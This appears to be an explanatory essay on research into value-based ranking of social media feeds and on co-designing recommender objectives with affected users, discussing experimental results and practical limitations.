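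In one experiment, 141 participants compared X's ranking of posts from their own feeds with a ranking by a single value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Everyone recognized feeds ranked by concern for nature, but participants did no better than chance at recognizing feeds ranked by avoiding upsetting others.

In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They found it harder to recognize their feeds when they had adjusted several values at once, although recognition eventually stopped falling.

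The new rankings were almost unrelated to X's, with an average similarity of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Engagement was therefore a very poor predictor of the order these users' chosen values would produce.

However, people can recognize a feed without benefiting from it. They may also want to see content that doesn't match their personal values, as when someone who cares about tradition likes to read about new technology. The system could reorder only the posts that X's engagement ranking had already supplied, so a value that was rare among them would stay rare.

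A more serious weakness of the rating scale, as a protection against harm, is that a post attacking tolerance gets the same 0 for tolerance as a post that has nothing to do with it. Someone who gives a positive weight only to tolerance would see tolerant posts first, followed by all the others in X's original order. A popular bigoted post could appear above a photo of a cloud. To lower bigoted posts, the user would have to find some other value they express and give it a negative weight.

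Even perfect ratings would leave out people who don't use the feed. A user can choose how much unpleasantness to put up with, but has no obvious right to choose how much abuse other people receive. Personal weights therefore seem better suited to ranking acceptable posts than to deciding which posts are acceptable. Because few people use the controls platforms already offer, someone would still have to choose the default weights.

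### Choosing the objective together

*Recommending With, Not For* proposes co-design, in which the people affected by a recommender help decide what its objective is, how to measure success, and whether it is good enough to launch. They should even be able to decide that no recommender is needed. The paper distinguishes this from consultation, in which designers ask for opinions and then make the decisions themselves.

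The participants would often disagree. On a music service, listeners may want to hear about new releases by their favorite artists, artists may want their new songs promoted over old hits, and the company needs to make a profit. Participants could agree on which goals come first, but the company would still control the data and the computers. Critics of similar projects in AI have found that some consist of a single workshop where people comment on a finished design.

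Metrics are another obstacle, because even experienced designers find them hard to interpret. Most people wouldn't know whether a harm weight should be 1 or 1.5. It might be easier to show them sample feeds and ask which they prefer. If a group prefers a feed of B and C to a feed of A and B, and also to a feed of C and D, its choices imply a weight between 0.5 and about 1.33.

Some effects don't show up in a sample feed, however. For example, nobody can tell from one list, or even from many lists for the same person, whether a service gives new artists a fair chance. Participants would need statistics for that, and help understanding them.

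It is also unclear how a few dozen participants could represent the users of a global platform. The paper suggests starting with small services that have a well-defined purpose, such as a recommender that an artists' collective sets up to help clients find the right artist. A larger platform might later combine the results of many local projects, but many of the methods this would require do not exist yet.
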